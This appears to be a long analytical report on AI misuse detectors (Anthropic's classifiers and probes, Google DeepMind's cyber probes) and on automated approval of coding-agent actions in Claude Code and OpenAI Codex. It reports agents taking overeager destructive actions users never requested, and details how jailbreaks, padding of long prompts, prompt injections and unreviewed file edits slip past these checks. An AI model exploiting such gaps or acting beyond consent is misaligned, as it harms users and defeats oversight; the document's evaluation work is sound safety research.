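A token that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. The probe is therefore not penalised for giving a low score to the harmless opening of an exchange that later turns harmful. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight, so training corrects it strongly.

The team tested its probes on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people paid to attack a system, and had used none of these red-teamers' work for training. The best probe, which read every layer of the model, missed about 1.4 percent of attacks. It caught nearly as many as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, but flagged more harmless scientific questions.

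Combining the two scores worked better than using either one alone or combining two separate language-model classifiers. The probe's scores also correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two language-model classifiers' scores did with each other, which suggests that the probe and the Haiku classifier are less likely to make the same mistakes. The results are limited because the attacks were recorded, so no attacker could adapt to the probe, and because the team chose the mixing weights on the same data it used to report the results. Equal weights did nearly as well, so the choice of weights probably didn't matter much.

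In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5 percent of them to the Haiku classifier. For those, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Since the probe uses almost no compute, average compute falls to about 0.055C, an eighth of the cascade's 0.43C, matching the eightfold saving the team reports.

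### A month in shadow mode

Before relying on the final system, Anthropic ran it in shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It flagged 0.05 percent of queries. The table compares the four systems, with 95 percent intervals calculated from the published counts.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Live traffic refused or flagged |
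|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011–0.0320 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.0001–0.0281 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 percent is a share of the old safeguards' computing overhead, not of the computing needed to run Claude. The column label used by Cunningham and colleagues, a percentage of computing overhead, is easy to misread. If the old safeguards added the 23.7 percent measured in 2025, the new ones would add about 0.8 percent. This estimate is rough because the old system in this comparison guarded a different model from the one in the 2025 measurement.

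Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073 percent of live traffic to 0.05 percent, when the new system is compared with Anthropic's own rebuilt version of the old one. The paper's abstract and introduction present a larger improvement by comparing the 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent of 2025. The final system also flags slightly more than the cascade did. A conference listing for *Constitutional Classifiers++* has a different abstract, which applies "production-grade" to the cascade, with its 5.4-fold saving and 0.036 percent refusal rate. Anyone who cites the paper for a "production-grade" result needs to say which system they mean.

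Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, so the flag rate is not exactly the false positive rate. But harmful queries are rare, so most flags were probably mistakes, and the false positive rate can hardly be much above 0.05 percent. The month in shadow mode doesn't measure what share of harmful queries the system missed, and it can't show how users behave once the system starts refusing them, for example whether they rephrase and try again.

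### How far the ranking is established

By the published rates, the exchange classifier was about twice as robust as the old system and the final system nearly four times as robust, but these rates are based on very few vulnerabilities. If vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. A 95 percent interval then covers the rates at which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low. For the old system's 13 vulnerabilities, the interval for the expected number is 6.9 to 22.2, and for the exchange classifier's 2 it is 0.24 to 7.2. Per thousand queries, that is 0.0100 to 0.0320 for the old system and 0.0011 to 0.0320 for the exchange classifier.

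The exchange classifier's interval contains almost all of the old system's, so the two could easily be equally vulnerable. Overlapping intervals don't prove there is no difference, but a direct comparison supports the same conclusion. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5 percent. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities would fall in its share by chance about a quarter of the time. The equivalent probability for the final system against the old one is about 15 percent.

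Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the old system, a result at least this good would occur about 4 or 5 percent of the time. This is moderate evidence that the newer designs as a group are more robust than the old one, but it does not establish how the three rank or show that adding the probe made the cascade harder to beat.

Even this calculation is generous, because queries in such a programme are not independent. One person with a promising idea may send thousands of variations on it. Anthropic also changed the rules between campaigns. For the cascade and the final system, it replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward, paid less for attacks that worked on only some questions, and gave participants sample questions and marking schemes. These changes could have raised or lowered the counts.

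Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of effort, which is its most reassuring result. By the 3/n rule of thumb, this is still compatible with as many as one universal jailbreak per 580 hours of similar effort. A small, determined group could spend that long in a few months, and the experts who beat the cascade were probably more productive per hour than the average participant.

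### Why Gemini's probes failed on long prompts

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind started with probes, so computing requirements were less of a problem for them. They wanted to detect prompts in which users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Cyber misuse is hard to detect because a harmful request can closely resemble a legitimate one from someone defending computer systems, and both resemble ordinary programming questions.

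A basic probe scores every token in the prompt and averages the scores. Suppose a harmful request contains 20 tokens that score 5 each, every harmless token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above zero. With 80 harmless tokens around the request, the average is 0.2 and the probe flags the prompt. If the user adds 900,000 tokens of program code, the average falls almost to −1 and the probe misses the request. This can happen even when the user isn't trying to evade the probe, because people often paste whole projects into a prompt.

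In the Google tests, a basic averaging probe missed 99 percent of attacks in long prompts. An "attention" probe, which learns which tokens to weight more heavily, missed 88 percent. Its weights still have to add up to one, so many harmless tokens can together outweigh the harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues say in one passage that this probe flags too much on long prompts, but in their own results it flagged no harmless long prompts and missed most of the attacks.

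### Taking a maximum over tokens

The remedy was to use the highest token score instead of the average, so that a harmful passage keeps its score however much harmless code surrounds it. Kramár and colleagues call this design MultiMax because it adds together several such maxima, each computed with its own learned weights.

Its weakness is that a longer prompt is more likely to trigger a false alarm. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly getting a high score, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm is 0.01 percent for a prompt of 100 tokens and 59 percent for one of 900,000. One MultiMax probe caught every long attack in the test but also flagged 82 percent of harmless long prompts.

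The probe the team selected takes a weighted average over each run of 10 consecutive tokens and uses the highest average as its score. A single odd token is therefore less likely to trigger it, and text outside those 10 tokens can't dilute the score. The table shows some of the published error rates.

| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Automated attacks missed |
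|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax probe (20 maxima) | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 38.5% |
| Selected probe (10-token windows) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The team kept four kinds of test data out of the main probes' training: harmless long prompts, long attacks, known jailbreaks and automated attacks. The training data included short attacks, ordinary short prompts, conversations over several turns, and harmless security questions that look like attacks. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The selected probe missed 3 percent of long attacks, which shows that it can handle a kind of input it never trained on.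 However, the team built the long prompts by surrounding short requests with public code, and real long prompts may be more varied.

Google used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to generate and test about 2,500 probe designs. AlphaEvolve independently produced the maximum-over-tokens idea, and its best design performed about as well as the selected probe. However, its designs faced a less strict test than the other probes, because the scoring used to select them included some long-context data.

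Training directly on long prompts also worked. An attention probe trained this way missed only 1.3 percent of long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the training machines' memory. A better design gave the team similar accuracy without that expense, which made it practical to keep trying new probes.

### The probe-to-model cascade and its cost

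Google's cascade has two thresholds. The system allows prompts that the probe scores below the lower threshold and treats those above the upper one as attacks. Only prompts that score in between go to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classifies them. Anthropic's probe can clear an exchange on its own but can't block one, because every exchange above its threshold gets a second check. Google's version saves more calls to the larger model, but it doesn't correct false alarms that score above the upper threshold.

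The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using Flash to classify every prompt. A cascade in which the probe passes some prompts to Flash had a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues say in one place that the best setting sends 8 percent of prompts to Flash, and in another that it sends about 3 percent. The uncertainty ranges for error are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence is much stronger for the saving than for the gain in accuracy.

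The paper also describes the probe as better than language models in one caption and as comparable to them in the introduction. "Comparable" is safer, because Flash has the lowest overall error of any single method in the main results, at 2.04 percent, against 2.64 percent for the selected probe. Flash also missed about half as many of the automated attacks as the probe did.

These overall errors are weighted averages in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a miss. The team chose this weighting because real attacks are very rare. It had earlier given misses only a fifth of their present weight. Under that weighting, the same probe design flagged just 0.2 percent of ordinary short prompts, but missed 17 percent of short attacks and 70 percent of automated ones. The team considered those miss rates too high, so it increased the weight on misses.

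### What the adaptive tests found

The team acknowledges that these techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. This limitation deserves particular attention because the test was fairly mild. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request only once to disguise it. The team counted an attack as successful only if the detector missed it and a grading model judged the reply at least as harmful as one from a version of Gemini without safety training. The selected probe missed 42 percent of these rewritten attacks.

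The team had first tried an attacker that used feedback to revise its attempts over ten rounds, but dropped it because it did no better than repeating the opening attempt ten times. The published miss rate therefore comes from an automated attacker with one try at each request, and skilled people with time to study the probe might do better. Kramár and colleagues say that probes can supplement other measures, including ones aimed at users rather than single prompts. Such measures could detect someone who keeps trying after repeated blocks, which a detector that judges each prompt separately cannot do.

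### What each team had to change

Anthropic changed the input to its detector, then reduced the compute needed to run it. Google mainly changed how its probe combined scores across tokens. Both found that a single token was too noisy to rely on and settled on short runs of text, 16 tokens in Anthropic's training and 10 in Google's selected probe.

The two probes differed more in their engineering. Anthropic's probe reads every layer of the model, and accuracy fell when the team used fewer layers. Storing and reloading that many activations takes longer than recomputing them, so Anthropic recomputes them during training. Google's probe reads a single layer from the middle of the model, which let the team save the activations once and try new designs quickly. Neither paper tests whether Google's window design would improve further if it read all the layers, though Kramár and colleagues suggest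 that the two approaches could be combined.

Google's published work covers only prompts. A detector that checks only prompts can't detect a harmful reply to an innocent-looking one. Anthropic moved away from judging prompts and replies separately because attackers had learned to exploit the separation. Kramár and colleagues call probes on the model's output an important direction for future work.

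The two teams also offer different evidence of readiness. Anthropic paid people to attack the complete system and published a flag rate from live traffic, but it gives no miss rate for real use. Google published detailed error rates on test sets and says its findings informed the probes deployed in Gemini. It does not say that the selected probe is the one in the product, and it gives no flag rate from live use. Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05 percent can't be compared with the 0.7 percent for Google's selected probe, because they come from different traffic and concern different kinds of misuse. At 0.7 percent, a detector acting alone would flag about 7,000 of every million ordinary prompts.

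Both papers cover accuracy in more detail than operation. Cunningham and colleagues warn that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the service end to end. But they don't say whether the system fails open or closed when the classifier is unavailable, or who responds to its flags.

### After release

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) later reported that one attack evaded Anthropic's deployed biology classifier on 92 to 100 percent of 25 harmful prompts across three Claude models, with less than a 5 percent loss of capability. The classifier may not be identical to the system in the January paper, and 25 prompts is a small sample. Even so, the result weakens the reassurance from that paper's finding that the disguises which got past the old classifiers also made the model much worse at science.

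Coverage also failed with no attacker involved. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August on a disclosure in Anthropic's own Risk Report that exchanges with contractors had run without the bioweapon classifiers for 11 months. The flag rate and the vulnerability counts therefore give no information about those 133 million exchanges.

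## An automated check that replaced human approval

The detectors at Anthropic and Google DeepMind check what people ask a model for, while Claude Code's auto mode checks what an agent is about to do. It replaces the person who would otherwise click "approve", so a developer can leave an agent working overnight without it stopping at the first command that needs her approval. Anthropic published tests of auto mode in March and August 2026, all of which it ran or commissioned. Independent researchers who used harder cases found that auto mode gave much less protection.

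### From preview to default

Claude Code users who didn't want to approve every command used to have two alternatives. They could set up a sandbox, which needs configuring for each new capability, or turn off the checks. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a third option, a research preview for Team plan customers in which a classifier decides which actions to allow. It warned that the classifier might still allow some risky actions, and recommended using auto mode in isolated environments.

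Five months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Companies on the Enterprise plan and customers of cloud providers still had to switch it on. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code have started in auto mode by default on every plan since version 2.1.283. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirmed this for version 2.1.322 on 12 November. Anthropic said in an update dated 22 October that auto mode would start rolling out the following week as the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

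When a script starts a run with nobody at the terminal, the run still begins in manual mode, and Claude Code denies any call that would need approval. If the developer schedules her overnight job this way, she has to choose auto mode herself or write rules that allow the calls in advance. If she types the request into a terminal before leaving, she gets auto mode unless she or her company has chosen another mode.

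### The path of a tool call

Claude Code applies the user's permission rules first, as it does in manual mode, but it suspends "allow" rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code. A rule that allows every Python command, for example, would let the most dangerous commands run without being checked by the classifier. Anthropic concedes that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

Claude Code runs some tool calls without checking them. An allowlist exempts tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text. The agent can also edit files inside the project without a check, because the user can review those edits through version control. The exceptions are protected files, such as the repository's internal records and Claude Code's own settings.

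Most other calls, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, go to the classifier. The classifier is a separate language model, originally Claude Sonnet 4.6 and now usually Sonnet 5. In the first stage, it answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the call, a second stage reasons before deciding. As in Anthropic's misuse cascade, only the second stage can block. But here both stages use the same model and input, so the second stage adds reasoning but no new information.

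The classifier follows written rules about what to block, what to exempt and which systems to trust. By default it trusts little beyond the project's own repository. It blocks mass deletion, sending private data to outside systems, disabling security controls and deploying to live systems, among many other things. A user can clear most blocks by authorising the action, but must name what makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the history of a particular shared branch.

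In the overnight job, these rules should stop the agent from emptying another team's staging database, because the developer never named it. They are less certain to stop it from using the live payment key, because the agent can read configuration files without a check, and the default rules let it send a key from a project's settings file to the service the key belongs to. Unless something in the conversation identifies the key as live, using it may look like normal work.

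A separate probe adds warnings to suspicious web pages, files and command output, but doesn't remove the text. To succeed, a prompt injection has to persuade the agent despite any warning and lead to an action that the classifier approves.

### What the classifier sees

The classifier sees the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and, in its current version, the project's standing instructions for Claude. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving an action, and removes the results of tool calls because an attacker could have planted instructions in them.

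When Anthropic also showed it the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions, possibly because the longer transcript was harder to read. The classifier had the lowest miss rate when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

This choice also hides useful evidence from the classifier. If the agent deletes "job 123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that number in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. If the agent runs a script that was already in the repository, the classifier may see little more than the script's name. It can judge the contents of a script the agent wrote, because they appear in an earlier tool call.

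Anthropic has since restored some of this information in a controlled form. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

Long sessions can erase restrictions that the developer sets in conversation. If she writes "don't push anything until I've looked at it", the classifier treats that as a reason to block a push. But it rereads the conversation at every check, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to make room. If the shortened version leaves out her message, the classifier no longer enforces the restriction. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule when the developer needs a firm guarantee.

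The agent can also delegate tasks to other agents, called subagents. A subagent receives its task as if a user had written it, so every task would look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with the real user's request. It also checks each of the subagent's actions and reviews the work at the end. If the classifier finds a problem in this final review, it only adds a warning to the subagent's report.

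### When the classifier blocks

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the decision. A false positive therefore usually results in one retry. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

An interactive session running at two in the morning would wait until the developer returned, because there is no user to ask. Anthropic wrote in March that Claude Code would end the process in runs without a terminal. Its current documentation describes a more permissive rule, under which the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. The limit therefore provides less protection in runs that nobody is watching.

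If the classifier returns no verdict, for example because the server times out, Claude Code denies the action. Auto mode therefore fails closed, which means some work is lost.

### The March tests

Anthropic tested the classifier on its employees' tool calls, real overeager actions from its internal records, and invented attempts to leak data. The 95 percent intervals in the table come from the published rates and sample sizes.

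| Test | Cases | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages | 95% interval, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls | 10,000 | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3–0.5% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% | about 8–30% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% | about 4–7% |

At a false positive rate of 0.4 percent, an overnight run of 400 harmless calls would have one or two wrong blocks, and reaching the limit of 20 blocks would take about 5,000 harmless calls. But wrong blocks probably cluster. If the classifier has no information that a server belongs to the shop, it may block every attempt to use it, and three blocks in a row pause the session.

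The 17 percent is nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 12 to nearly one in three. The sample is also biased because it contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. Overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing, and those may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. The overnight developer's request to "tidy up along the way" could lead to the same mistake. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

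### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's case for replacing human approval depends on approval fatigue, the tendency of people to stop reading an agent's repeated permission requests and simply accept them. Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March figures, and 97 percent according to its August figures. These rates alone are weak evidence of fatigue, because a perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve 97 percent of commands if 97 percent were harmless.

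Many users also avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. For these users, auto mode added a check where there had been little or none.

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

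Testers refused 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 percent). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent) and would have allowed only six of the commands that testers refused. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat.

The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but testers already missed about 83 percent near the start, so fatigue within a session can't be the main reason for the low score. Testers may already have been in the habit of approving, or they may not have cared, since the code wasn't theirs and a mistake wouldn't have affected them. An engineer about to change her own company's database has much stronger reasons to read the prompt.

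The study is therefore good evidence that the classifier beats habitual clicking, but it doesn't compare the classifier with careful review. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which favours a classifier whose main weakness is ambiguous consent. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post that shares its title with Anthropic's, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but points out that it still let 11 percent of the commands through.

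### Sessions flagged for review

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harmful actions at or above that level that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of flagged sessions in auto mode.

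These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the difference could come from how often the safety systems flag each mode. In an invented example, 10 of every 1,000 sessions cause serious harm in each mode, and the systems flag all 10. If they flag 160 of every 1,000 manual sessions in total but 420 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, the harmful shares are 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though both modes are equally dangerous.

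Users also choose their mode, so they may switch to manual approval when a task is risky, which would make manual sessions look worse. The comparison would be stronger if Anthropic had assigned modes at random, or at least compared similar tasks and reported how often each mode led to a flag.

### Attacks by outside testers

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by providing it with more information about the environment, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those that the old one had caught.

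The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent, but this figure includes attacks Anthropic had used to make the improvements as well as unseen ones. If the unseen set also started at 12 percent, the reported changes would bring it to about 7.8 percent (6 percent still missed, plus 2 percent of the 88 percent caught before, now newly missed). The improvement therefore seems to carry over to similar new attacks. Anthropic warns against reading 7 percent as a miss rate for real use, because the attacks were deliberately more malicious than anything it expects Claude to do unprompted.

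Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to build 72 prompt injection scenarios and run each one ten times per model. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts per model succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

However, the same attacks succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time, on average, when Anthropic's latest models ran with no permission checks. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. At that rate, there would be no successful attacks on any of the three models about one time in seven, even if auto mode added no protection. The test is evidence that the models resist these attacks, but it provides very little evidence about the classifier.

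The 720 attempts also came from 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times, so they may not be independent. If they were, the 3/n rule would put the true success rate below about 0.4 percent. If the repetitions of a scenario nearly always have the same outcome, the effective sample is 72 and the limit rises to about 4 percent. The attackers had optimised their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker who studied auto mode itself might do better.

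Researchers can learn what a check adds by testing it on harmful calls, whether or not an agent would ever request them. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) do this in *Ajar* for five defences, including auto mode. For each task in the AgentDojo benchmark, they generate tool calls that the task doesn't need, such as paying a stranger when the user only wanted to update the rent. They present these calls to the defence at every point where the agent could act, and give more weight to irreversible harm. The defences varied widely in how much unneeded access they left open, and neither the number of successful attacks nor the number of completed tasks predicted that amount.

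### Independent tests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on requests whose purpose was clear but whose scope or risk was not. The 128 prompts, about running and maintaining software systems, led to 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81 percent of the harmful actions, with a 95 percent interval of 73.8 to 87.4 percent.

More than a third of the 253 actions never reached the classifier, because they were edits inside the project. When the usual clean-up command wasn't available, agents often edited the files that recorded the system's state, with much the same effect. In clean-up tasks, auto mode missed 92.9 percent of the harmful actions. Anthropic leaves such edits unchecked because users can review them later. That reasoning holds for source code, but not when another program acts on the edited file before anyone looks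 at it.

The classifier also performed poorly on the 160 actions it did check. It missed 70.3 percent of the harmful ones. It blocked the other 29.7 percent, but it also blocked 31.9 percent of the harmless ones, so a block gave no useful indication of whether an action was harmful. Ji and colleagues chose ambiguous requests on purpose, so their result doesn't contradict the 17 percent miss rate that Anthropic measured on different cases. Their result shows how much the miss rate depends on the clarity of the request. Ji and colleagues tested the spring version, which predates the changes Anthropic made in response to Apollo's attacks.

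Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, studied harm that isn't visible in the command itself. For example, the standard command for clearing out old build files might delete only those files in one project but all the source code in another, depending on a file the command refers to. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool deleted or overwrote something. Each had a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They also used 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of ordinary development requests that can lead to harm.

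The researchers compared auto mode with Caper, their own alternative. Caper first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. A model then reads a short report of what the command did and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state.

| Approval method | Harmful outcomes, SABER | Harmful outcomes, hidden harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
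| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

On the hidden-harm tasks, the gap between auto mode and no approval is nine tasks out of 102, which could easily be chance. The much larger gap between auto mode and Caper comes from a fairer comparison, because both ran inside Claude Code with the same models, whereas the agent without approval ran in a different program. Wu and colleagues used a GLM model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so they tested auto mode's design, and the table doesn't give the error rates of the product Anthropic ships. A better classifier would still struggle to judge a program whose contents it can't see.

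Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, so it needs the network switched off. A malicious tool might also detect the rehearsal and do nothing harmful until later. Wu and colleagues didn't test attackers who try this.

Willison raised the same weakness in August. He described a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files before running the tests. The program that fetches the files is malicious. He doubted that any version of auto mode could prevent this, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

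### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem of approval fatigue, including users who had allowed every command beginning with "python". Codex normally runs commands inside a sandbox and asks for approval when it needs to go outside. With Auto-review, a second agent answers that request. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes who reviews the request but doesn't widen what the sandbox allows.

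In OpenAI's internal example, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and need no review. The automated reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and denies seven. Codex finds another way to continue after four of the denials and stops to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

Trębacz and colleagues found that the automated reviewer approved 99.1 percent of requests that users had already approved. That is a reasonable measure of convenience, but if those users were clicking out of habit, some of the requests should have been refused. On synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3 percent of overeager actions and 99.3 percent of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or send data out. When the team added injections that deleted or altered data, the catch rate for injections fell to 90.2 percent, mainly because the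 reviewer judged some of the damage too minor to block.

Trajectory Labs' test for Anthropic suggests a lower catch rate. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent with Auto-review. Auto-review made a measurable difference here, unlike in the Claude results, because the model alone was less resistant to attacks. Nearly a third as many attacks still succeeded with it. Some may have used browser actions that never reached the reviewer, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon after the test.

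Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees, and their own red-teamers misled the reviewer into approving commands. They also say it isn't a defence against a model that hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox. Auto mode similarly doesn't review edits inside the project, though Codex's sandbox at least limits what unreviewed commands can reach. Both companies' automated reviewers also consider the user's wishes. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the reviewer may approve even a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently authorised it.

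### Where Anthropic still recommends human review

In March, Anthropic described the 17 percent miss rate as a large improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approved every action. It said auto mode did not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, but still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on.

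Some of the customers Anthropic presents as successes make the same distinction. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro describes starting an agent at ten at night and finding three finished sets of code changes in the morning. The agent had a measurable target, and Nuro's engineers had blocked the most dangerous commands with "deny" rules. An engineer at Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, switches out of auto mode when he works on production systems and checks each call by hand.

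Gusto also found that auto mode had blocked something in about 10 percent of sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is effective. But at the 0.4 percent false positive rate from March, false positives alone would block something in about 10 percent of sessions if each session had about 26 harmless calls. Gusto would have to look at what the classifier blocked to know whether it was preventing harm.

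## When it is responsible to deploy an imperfect safeguard

Every safeguard described so far misses something, so a company that waits for a perfect one will never release any. Anthropic released auto mode after a test in which it missed 17 percent of overeager actions. The argument for releasing a safeguard in that state has five premises:

1. What people do now is worse.
2. The safeguard lowers the harm per unit of use.
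3. Use does not grow enough to cancel that gain.
4. Users know what risk remains.
5. The company can reverse the step.

If the first three hold, release lowers total harm. The other two concern whether people knowingly accept the remaining risk and what happens if the company is wrong.

### Choosing the baseline

Some people check nothing their agent does, some click "approve" out of habit, and some read every command. In Anthropic's study, paid testers approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands, while auto mode approved 11 percent. The testers' rate can serve as an estimate for people who approve out of habit. Suppose for illustration that a careful reviewer would approve 2 percent.

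Suppose 100 developers each have an agent that requests one harmful action. Ninety approve the request out of habit, and ten read it carefully. The ten careful developers work on live systems, where a harmful action does 100 units of damage, compared with one unit elsewhere.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions let through | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone approves by hand | 77.6 | 97.4 |
| Everyone uses the classifier | 11.0 | 119.9 |
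| Only the habitual approvers use the classifier | 10.1 | 29.9 |

Moving everyone to the classifier stops most of the harmful actions but raises the damage by 23 percent, because it replaces the ten people who reviewed actions better than it does and had the most to protect. A fair baseline is therefore what each group of users would do without the classifier, weighted by what their agents can access. Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes personally corresponds to the last row, if careful reviewers keep reviewing once auto mode is the default.

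Some people would not run the agent at all without auto mode. The developer at the web shop would not have approved commands at two in the morning. She might instead have moved the payment code herself over the next few days and made her own mistakes. A fair assessment of her case would compare the agent's mistakes in auto mode with the ones she would have made, which Anthropic's figures don't cover.

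### How much growth cancels the gain

Total harm is the number of sessions multiplied by the harm per session. Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. If those rates applied to all sessions, 1,000 manual sessions would produce 63 harmful ones, the same number as 2,625 sessions in auto mode. The benefit of auto mode's lower rate would therefore be cancelled if the number of sessions grew more than about 2.6-fold.

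The same division (the old rate over the new one) gives very different answers for other tests of auto mode:

| Comparison | Rate before | Rate with auto mode | Growth that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers, clearly dangerous commands | 86.4% | 11.0% | 7.9 times |
| Flagged sessions, manual approval | 6.3% | 2.4% | 2.6 times |
| SABER development tasks, no approval | 19.7% | 14.8% | 1.3 times |
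| Tasks with hidden harm, no approval | 71.6% | 62.7% | 1.1 times |

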